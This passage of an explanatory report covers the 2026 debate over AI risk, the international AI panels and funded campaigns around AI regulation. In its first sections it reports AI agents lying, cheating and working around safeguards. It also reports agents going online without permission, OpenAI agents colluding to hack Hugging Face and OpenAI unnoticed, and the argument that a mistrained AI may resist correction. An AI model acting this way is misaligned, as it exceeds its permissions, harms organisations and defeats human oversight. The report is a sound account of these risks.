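Governments have to decide while this disagreement lasts. The UN AI Panel warned in its *Preliminary Report* that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to use. But a government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work or delays useful products.

People who forecast different probabilities of a catastrophe can disagree about whether a rule is worth adopting, even if they agree about everything else. Suppose that a rule would halve the probability. It is worth adopting if it costs less than half the original probability multiplied by the loss from the catastrophe. For someone who puts the probability at 20%, the rule is worth up to 10% of the loss. For someone who puts it at 0.12%, the rule is worth up to 0.06%. If the rule costs 1% of the loss, the first person would therefore support it, while the second would find that it costs about 17 times what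 it is worth.

Waiting to regulate makes sense if better evidence will arrive before the harm does and regulation would still work by then. With CFCs, governments could start with moderate limits and tighten them later, because ozone loss was gradual. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly doubt there would be time to tighten initial limits.

Experts might reduce their disagreement by agreeing beforehand on what evidence should trigger action, though they can still disagree about whether a company has reached an agreed threshold. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the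 threshold.

### The main positions

Experts who expect a loss of control base their argument on how developers train AI systems. Developers train a system until it behaves well in tests, rather than writing its goals line by line, and they cannot yet reliably inspect what it has learned. A system that has learned a slightly different goal from the one developers intended may behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction even without malice or consciousness. If AI also speeds up AI research, safety researchers will have less time to find such faults before the next, more capable system arrives.

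The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation from METR's findings, full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors) may be less than a year away. He accepted that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear and companies could choose to stop. In *AI #194*, he reported that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months".

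Mowshowitz also warned against treating a quiet 2027 as proof that people worried about AI were wrong. He is right that one uneventful year cannot refute a forecast of, say, 20%. But forecasters who give such estimates year after year should lose credibility if nothing happens, and they would be easier to judge if they said in advance what they expect to see first.

The best-known alternative view is that AI is powerful but its effects may arrive slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They treat such a bottleneck as a starting point for asking whether trials could be faster and still safe.

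Kapoor and colleagues base their view of recursive self-improvement on "a growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended work. AI has improved rapidly at the first kind, and most tests of its research ability use tasks of that kind. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results.

They also doubt that making AI models safe can be the main defence. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A model that helps to write a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so part of the defence has to come from other measures, such as email filters. By 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were calling society's resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

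The two positions conflict most directly over whether slow adoption offers any protection. Hospitals and law firms that adopt AI cautiously would not help much if a system became dangerous inside the company building it. Kapoor and colleagues answer that research has bottlenecks too, including the judgement that open-ended work requires. METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found none that would stop progress within a year, but it had little confidence in that result, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

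Other critics want to focus on the harm that AI already does. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes their concerns about biased facial recognition and hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers, and names the computer scientist Timnit Gebru as a leading critic. There is much better evidence for these harms than for a future loss of control, and their victims can be identified. Some of these critics add that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. It may, but a government can regulate both present harms and future risks, and a rule that opens companies' systems to inspection could help with both.

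Optimists emphasise the harm that delay could do. If AI can speed up medical research, restricting it could lead to deaths that nobody will count. The investor Marc Andreessen also argues, according to TPR, that earlier waves of automation created more jobs than they destroyed. This is evidence about unemployment, but not about whether a more capable system would remain under control.

### What 2026 has settled

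The disputants agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

| Subject | Accepted on several sides | Still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI is improving quickly at tasks with checkable answers | Whether open-ended work will follow |
| AI research | AI cannot yet do the most important parts alone | Whether faster research will keep accelerating |
| Agents | Some act against instructions or get round safeguards | Whether this could become a lasting loss of control |
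| Society | Governments and other institutions need to adapt | Whether they will have time |

The second row is the most surprising. Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected the agents' papers, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their researchers and contributes little on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change. METR also says that relying on checkable tasks may have led it to overestimate the acceleration, and Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar objection.

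Some older questions have been settled. Cotra recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without a person supervising each step. Companies now do all three. She adds that there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards to complete a task.

The incidents of summer 2026 were more serious. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gone online without permission and done things nobody had approved. According to TPR, groups of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting anyone. These incidents make it hard to maintain that AI systems do only what people tell them to.

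But these incidents don't show that an agent could keep control of what it breaks into or survive an attempt to shut it down, which is closer to what the forecasters had wanted to know. A sceptic can see them as security failures that better isolation would prevent. Someone who expects loss of control can answer that the agents behaved roughly as predicted and that more capable ones will be harder to isolate. Researchers can't use a count of incidents to choose between these readings unless they also know how many tasks agents completed normally, and the companies hold those records.

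METR's findings also changed some minds. Its staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research usually becomes harder as it advances, but most of those on the project now believe one is under way. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% in 2026. These people already took the danger seriously, so their change of mind did not bring the two camps closer.

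Cotra doubts the evidence on AI risk will ever be as strong as it is for tobacco or climate change. She still thinks scientists could agree in time on enough to justify serious technical standards, partly because rapid AI progress also produces new evidence quickly. For that to happen, scientists outside AI companies would need access to the evidence.

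## What has slowed the international panels on AI?

Governments began commissioning assessments of AI while experts still disagreed widely about its risks. Two panels now report to them, the International AI Safety Report and the UN AI Panel, and both have so far published in time for the meetings they were meant to inform. Governments have argued mostly about who should control a panel and what should follow from its findings.

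### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The 28 countries at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, including the United States and China, wanted an assessment that became the International AI Safety Report. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), its writers should work towards a consensus and explain where and why experts disagree. They can record dissenting views if differences remain.

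Each edition of the International AI Safety Report was timed for a summit on AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026 before the New Delhi summit. A yearly report proved too slow to keep up with the field, so two short updates also came out in late 2025.

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The team had done nearly all the work before Donald Trump returned to office that January. Britain, China and the European Union backed the 2026 edition too, but the United States did not. Bengio confirmed this to *Time*, which reported that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to support the final one. It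 was unclear whether they objected to a finding or did not want to back an international document.

The United States' refusal to back the report did not change the text, which the writers control. But governments find it harder to dismiss an assessment they have backed, and American support matters because American companies build many of the systems the report covers.

### How governments designed the UN panel

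The Bletchley process began with a small group of invited countries. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken no part in any influential international process on AI governance. In September 2024, UN members agreed to create their own panel and an annual meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

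Working out the details took most of 2025. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists consultations from January, a first full draft in March and five rounds of reading by mid-May. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, on 26 August without a vote, although the United States could have asked for one. That same morning, the United States cast the only vote against a separate text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

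The hardest argument was over the role of governments. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted a way for governments to give the panel administrative and governance guidance, as well as more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke calls the proposed link tenuous, but he was a party to the dispute, and the other side evidently thought it would matter.

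Countries left out of earlier discussions wanted a process they could regard as legitimate, while richer countries feared that officials would damage the panel's scientific credibility. A panel needs both legitimacy and credibility. Under the compromise, the Secretary-General gives "due consideration" to governments' nominations and the Assembly appoints the members. The panel's co-chairs also meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views, but governments cannot edit what the panel writes.

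A stronger role for governments might have given most of them more reason to use the findings. It might not have won over the United States, which has also left the IPCC even though it could contest every line of a summary there.

#### Rules, staff and money

The resolution does not specify how the panel should make its rules. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member governments that decides matters such as conflicts of interest and report approval. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague text.

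The vagueness probably helped the AI panel start quickly. The new panel on chemicals and waste, by contrast, got stuck on its detailed rules at its first session. But a panel without clear public rules has less to cite in its defence if it is accused of handling a dispute unfairly. In February 2026, Britain's representative urged the AI panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

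Governments also tried to protect the panel from the influence of UN bodies. Oweke explains that these bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, so they have a reason to steer a new panel towards their own interests. Member states wanted the secretariat to draw on a working group of many agencies, rather than have the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run it alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies in supporting roles. The panel states in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that the people who help with drafting answer to panel members on matters of substance.

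The resolution provides no new money. It asks the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, which must be public. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. Fudan University observes that rich countries and a few foundations still finance many bodies meant to serve the global South. Nothing suggests that the panel's donors influenced its findings, but the panel, unlike the UN's radiation committee, depends on donors who can stop giving at any time.

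#### Members from industry

Almost all governments agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, but by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big American ones. No more than two members can have the same employer, which limits the influence of any single company but not of the industry as a whole. Members must keep disclosing conflicts of interest after their appointment, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures and does not specify what happens if a member has a serious conflict.

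Counting current employers gives only a rough measure of industry ties. Jian Wang, for example, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a research laboratory. Excluding everyone with such a background would remove people who know how companies build and test their systems, which is hard for outsiders to learn. Four members out of 40 cannot outvote the rest, but they could have more influence on subjects where few colleagues can check what they say, so readers would benefit from knowing who drafted which chapter.

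#### What governments removed from the plan

Two changes late in the negotiations narrowed what the panel and the Dialogue could achieve. The first concerned military AI. The June 2025 draft confined only the resolution itself to civilian uses. The July draft extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly kept that wording. The panel has since taken the limit to mean that it cannot cover the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military domain. Many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, so a government could challenge a finding by arguing that it concerns military use.

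The second change concerned what would happen after the reports. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) compares the drafts. The June draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The July draft replaced this with negotiations on a declaration. Under the final text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only hold consultations to agree on "common understandings", which will feed into a later review. Governments had weakened the link between the panel's evidence and policy a year before the panel published anything.

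### The vote on the members

In February 2026 the Secretary-General submitted his list of 40 names to the General Assembly, and this time the United States asked for a vote. On 12 February the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. More than 70 of the UN's 193 members did not take part. AP reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

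The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the meeting record, the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, she urged the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

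The panel can only review existing research and may not prescribe policy, so nothing it publishes can bind an American company, and the charge of regulation does not fit its mandate. The charge fits the Global Dialogue a little better, although the Dialogue can't make binding rules either. The complaint about selection has more substance. According to AP, the Secretary-General, António Guterres, answered that three UN bodies had independently reviewed the candidates. His answer does not explain why they preferred one qualified candidate to another.

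Other governments replied mainly by defending the UN's role. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' group and China, regretted the vote and called for international frameworks that let poorer countries help shape the rules. Spain argued that no state could govern AI adequately by itself. Mexico praised the balance of countries and disciplines on the list. The European Union, joined by Canada, Australia and others, asked the members to protect their scientific independence, saying the panel's legitimacy would depend on it. China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with less capacity as a "core issue".

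Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Its representative said Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a managerial role at a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The objection resembles the worry about members from technology companies. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, but their employers could still influence them.

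### What 40 experts could agree on

The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, told reporters that they had written the text in about a month and a half. In describing its process, the panel mentions no outside review before publication and puts wider consultation with external experts after it. This was perhaps unavoidable for a first report on such a schedule, but errors that the IPCC's reviewers would catch in a draft may reach governments.

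Even on the shorter cycle, the report was soon out of date. It cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR's estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). The panel can issue briefs on single subjects between reports, though Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny.

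In the report, the panel concludes that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. It finds that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. The panel's broad membership also seems to have led it to cover subjects that a group from a few rich countries might have overlooked. One example is a medical translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which "intravenous antibiotics" became "intravenous insecticides".

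#### The floor of their concern

At the launch, recorded in the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, Ressa said that bringing 40 scientists together had pushed the text towards the centre, and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on".

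The report's disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. The report is therefore not limited to points on which all 40 members agree, and the disclaimer does not identify the points in dispute.

Panels that require broad agreement leave out claims that only a minority of members finds convincing. Some of these will be warnings, as Ressa implied, but others may be reassuring, such as an argument that progress is about to slow. Unless readers know what the members left out, they cannot tell whether the full range of views is more worrying than the published text.

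The panel can still mention a danger its members disagree about if the wording is loose enough. For example, it warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Members can accept this sentence whether they consider a catastrophe fairly likely or very improbable, so their agreement does not extend to the probability, which a government would most like to know.

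When answering questions, Bengio described one scenario in which AI soon reaches a plateau and another in which it speeds up its own development, and said he did not know which would happen. Scientists who disagree about the odds could agree on a set of scenarios and publish how likely each member considers them. The panel describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreement, so it would not need new powers to do this. The procedures for the International AI Safety Report already allow dissenting views.

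The preliminary report lists subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs, economic growth and the environment, and how much it helps people without state backing make biological weapons. These are gaps in the evidence, but governments also need to know where experts interpret the same evidence differently.

Agreement between the two AI panels should not count as independent confirmation. Bengio leads one and helps to lead the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for some of its main statements on governance, including that governments face an evidence dilemma. A panel that reviews existing research would be expected to cite an earlier review, but the UN panel's report adds little confirmation on those points unless its members checked the underlying studies.

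#### Science and policy at the launch

Reporters repeatedly asked why the panel made no recommendations. Bengio replied that facts become distorted when people mix them with preferences, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. Ressa said that making no recommendations made the report usable in Washington and Beijing as well as Manila.

The separation was less complete than they suggested. Guterres opened the event by telling governments "do not wait" and warning of the consequences of AI advancing without shared rules. Ressa herself said that the most urgent change was to regulate systems of persuasion and manipulation instead of individual pieces of content. In its report, the panel also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuing discussions between AI developers, governments and scientists. These suggestions may all be sensible, but a critic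 who already believes that the panel is a step towards UN regulation could quote them. It is also awkward for a UN panel to suggest a larger role for the UN.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Under resolution 79/325, governments and others at the Dialogue hear and discuss the panel's report, and the co-chairs then write a summary. The meeting had no mandate to negotiate rules, so the absence of new ones does not show that governments rejected the science.

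### The November vote

In November 2026 the subject returned to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and gives every UN member a vote. Russia proposed a resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to 72news.ru, its title referred to supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The text also affirmed the UN's central role in discussions of AI, called for wider access to the technology for developing countries and opposed letting a few states and companies monopolise it. The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Brazil, India and China voted in favour.

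Reports differ on how many countries abstained. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, gives 47. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, gives 42. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution at the same session, so it may have confused the two votes. The result is the same with either figure. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

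Fifty-seven countries voted against a resolution supporting the UN's AI panel, but this does not mean they all opposed the panel, since many had helped to appoint it nine months earlier. EconoTimes summarises the reasons they gave. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

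Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology. Some may have been, but the procedural complaint is also plausible, since governments had already agreed on a timetable for discussing AI governance and the draft could have given some positions an early advantage. Even Mexico, which voted in favour, called for respect for the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

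| What the objection concerned | Who raised it |
|---|---|
| The UN's authority over AI | The United States, in February |
| The choice of members | The United States and Ukraine, in February |
| Procedure or lack of agreement | Britain, the European Union, and Canada with Australia and New Zealand, in November |
| The draft's treatment of technologies | The United States, in November |
| Money for poorer countries to take part in the next Dialogue | Zambia, which abstained in November |
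| Russia's sponsorship | Nobody, in the reported statements |
| The panel's scientific findings | Nobody, in the reported statements |

Diplomats may have had unstated reasons. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many Western governments have been reluctant to give it a diplomatic success, and they might have tried to amend Russia's draft if Mexico had proposed the same text. The August 2025 resolution, on which Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, passed without a vote. But Russia's draft also had different contents, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the sponsor mattered.

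The lack of objections to the science is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. In February there were no findings to dispute, and in November governments were debating a political text, not the report. A vote on a different matter doesn't show whether a government accepts a finding or ignores it.

### What has stalled?

Governments' quarrels have not stopped the international panels on AI from publishing. The UN AI Panel published a report less than five months after its appointment, and it plans a fuller one for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. However, secrecy and missing evidence limit what the panels can conclude.

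It is harder to judge whether governments accept the findings, because neither AI panel asks them to approve anything. The IPCC's approval sessions are slow, but they produce a text that governments have publicly accepted. Most governments support the UN AI Panel as an institution, but there is no comparable record of what they think of its conclusions. The United States, which has the most computing power, opposes the panel and withheld its support from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so acceptance is most doubtful there.

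The process has clearly stalled on joint action. The Russian technology news site CNews reported that the United States and China took opposite positions at the UN Security Council in September 2026. The American representative rejected global governance of AI and the transfer of responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served certain powers' attempts to keep their technological superiority through monopoly. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China in AI and intended to stay ahead.

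China's support for cooperation also has limits. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to the confidential inner workings of its models. It also argues that the United States has little reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Many developing countries put access to the technology before strict rules. These interests would remain even if a report persuaded everyone of the risks.

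Chatham House also argues that nations can no longer agree on basic facts, and that agreements are impossible without a shared assessment of risk. The UN panel's experience does not fit the first claim well. Experts from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran, agreed on a substantial text within months. However, they served in a personal capacity, so their agreement does not show what their governments would sign.

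Missing evidence also contributes to the lack of action. The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that developers and governments rarely measure whether these instruments work. So even a government that accepts every warning in the report would learn little about which rules to adopt.

After the New York meeting, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue should continue, as part of a review during the session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can decide this by a vote, whereas the parties to the Rotterdam Convention need consensus to list asbestos. The United States therefore can't end the panel alone, though it would remain free not to act on the panel's findings.

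## Is there an organised campaign to deny AI risk, or to exaggerate it?

In the United States, supporters and opponents of AI regulation accuse each other of running paid campaigns, and each side has some evidence. Technology investors have financed attacks on politicians who want to regulate AI, and donors who fear AI have financed advertisements warning about it. Paying for a message is common and usually legal, and it does not make the message false. A lobbyist can argue that a rule would cost too much without denying any scientific finding, and a donor can pay to publicise a real danger.

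### Election money

The largest industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on American election campaigns but cannot give money to candidates. The group's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, according to *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026). A spokesman said the group supports politicians who want "a smart national regulatory framework for AI".

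Leading the Future copied a strategy that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the group's advertisements would discuss subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant leaving out AI. An advertisement about immigration may help defeat a supporter of AI rules without making any claim about AI, true or false.

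Supporters of stricter AI oversight have super PACs too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which backs candidates who share that view. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI bill. Bores lost. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, the industry network, spent $8.2 million against him. If both counts are right, the safety side spent more on that race than the industry did.

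Some of the money is hard to trace. The Intercept also reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Pigman notes that Public First Action, the group that received Anthropic's donation, can also keep its funders anonymous.

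Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost in November, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Brockman had already withdrawn a further $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. But the election results are a poor measure of the group's influence, because it spent most of its money on candidates who were likely to win anyway. Legislators who fear an expensive campaign may also drop a bill before anyone spends money against them.

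### Paid influencers and anonymous accounts

In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED on an influencer campaign by Build American AI, a sister nonprofit of Leading the Future. The campaign had tried to recruit Lorenz, a journalist. According to the newsletter Obsolete, a marketing agency offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. In an earlier phase, influencers had praised American AI in posts about family routines and personal productivity, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

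The evidence for this campaign is strong, because an agency employee explained its purpose and several influencers described the offers. The sponsor was sometimes hidden. WIRED found one post that carried an advertising label but did not name the client. The Russian news site The Insider later found that someone had edited the post to name Build American AI. The campaign tried to frighten people about Chinese AI rather than tell them that AI is safe. In its scripts, it warned that China might take American jobs and personal data if it won the race.

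OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with either group and had given them no money or other support. It has said that Brockman donates in a personal capacity. Obsolete disputes how separate OpenAI is from the groups. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, helped set up Leading the Future, though he says he is no longer involved in its daily work. In June the head of Build American AI referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, and OpenAI again denied being one.

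Build American AI also paid a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics of the industry. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a campaign group critical of AI companies, had reported this shortly before. Leading the Future replied that a third-party vendor had used the platform without its knowledge, and that it had ended the vendor's contract.

In *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston linked Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "Jonathan Doomer", posed as such a person and posted violent imagery, including an assault rifle. If the same people ran both accounts, they were inventing an extremist to discredit real critics.

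Part of the evidence is timing. The account "Doomers are dumb" appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its founding papers in July 2025. It started posting about AI that October, on the same day as another account, "Jonathan Doomer", and around the time the group began campaigning in public. The shared date suggests that the two accounts were connected. The dates are weaker evidence of a link to Build American AI, because other people were also joining the argument about AI at that time.

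### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 170 million views. In the following weeks, many accounts attacked him and other people who warn about AI. Some called them a cult, and others linked them to the political left or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and finances much AI safety work.

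Johnston studied these attacks in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts and sorted their arguments into nine lines of attack. All nine existed before the resignation but rose sharply after it. Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and other political groups.

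Johnston's study shows that people with an interest in the outcome were prominent in the backlash, but not that anyone directed them. Coxon's post was the biggest AI story of the month, so independent critics would also have become more active then. Johnston searched for attacks and then examined who had made them, but had no comparable sample of people who defended Coxon or stayed out of the dispute. Some prominent attackers had no known industry ties. Johnston also accepts that many well-funded groups are trying to spread the opposite message.

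Model Republic's November study, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, has better evidence. In it, Philip Dowdell examined links that influencers shared on X. The links sent readers through an intermediate address before they reached the article, and Dowdell connected that address with Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays influencers for clicks and other actions. Many of the links also carried a tag naming the firm. He found at least two dozen AI-related campaigns involving more than 80 influencers, most of whom did not say that anyone had paid them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

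In January, Johnston's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026) relied on similar wording as evidence of payment. More than a dozen conservative influencers had posted much the same things against a bill restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Tracked links are better evidence, but they identify the firm that counted the clicks, not the client who paid it. Dowdell himself says only that the influencers were "likely" paid, though one post named Build American AI as its sponsor.

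The content of the campaigns makes a single organiser unlikely. Build American AI warned about China, while several of the Urban Legend campaigns defended selling Nvidia's chips there. Others attacked OpenAI as "woke", although OpenAI's president helps to finance Build American AI's sister group. Urban Legend also works for many clients on unrelated subjects. The simplest explanation is that several groups with different interests hired the same firm.

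### How companies influence regulation

A broader study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), looked at influence on governments instead of the public. It lists 27 ways companies can bend regulation towards their own interests, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and playing down harms. The team, from Trinity College Dublin, Edinburgh and other universities, searched 100 news articles for examples of these and found 249.

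The most common justification, in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape came next at 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. These arguments are about the value of rules and don't address the evidence of harm. The category closest to organised denial is "undermining risks/harms", which means hiding, disregarding or minimising them. However, the team most often found reports of companies ignoring or misinterpreting existing laws.

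The numbers depend heavily on how the team chose and read the articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum because they seemed relevant, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters stories. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article independently. Their labels matched exactly on 21 articles, overlapped partly on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of labels. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how far companies have captured regulators, or whether any of these activities changed a law.

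The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* presents as its main result that AI companies resemble the tobacco, drug and oil industries. That similarity comes partly from the method, because the team drew on studies of those industries to make its list of activities. Many of the activities are also common outside those industries. Charities, for example, lobby and meet privately with officials, so a list of activities cannot show that an industry is acting in bad faith.

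### Is the alarm manufactured?

Critics on the political left as well as the right make the opposite charge. One version is that AI companies exaggerate future dangers for profit. *Views on AI aren't binary*, from 2023, lists several ways this could help them. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful, which attracts publicity and investment. It can lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones cannot. It can also draw regulators' attention away from ordinary products that may discriminate or misuse data.

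Kayser-Bril, who writes for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, makes the last of these arguments. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing large language models, but none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were mainly discussing existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

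This sequence fits a strategy of distraction, but it has other explanations. ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before the call for a pause, so politicians had a new reason to think about more powerful systems. Executives who feared AI might also have refused to stop unless their competitors did. Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents, and thinks executives more likely noticed how well the warning worked than agreed on it in secret.

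David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, suspects a different commercial motive. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would hold back smaller competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", but he thought companies were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence.

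Sacks's concern about competition is reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who regulate AI hastily may give influence to the companies they mean to restrain, partly because those companies understand the technology better than regulators do. But a rule can both protect large companies and reduce a real danger. To decide whether such a rule is worth having, a government needs to know its effects on safety and competition, which the motives of the companies that asked for it would not establish.

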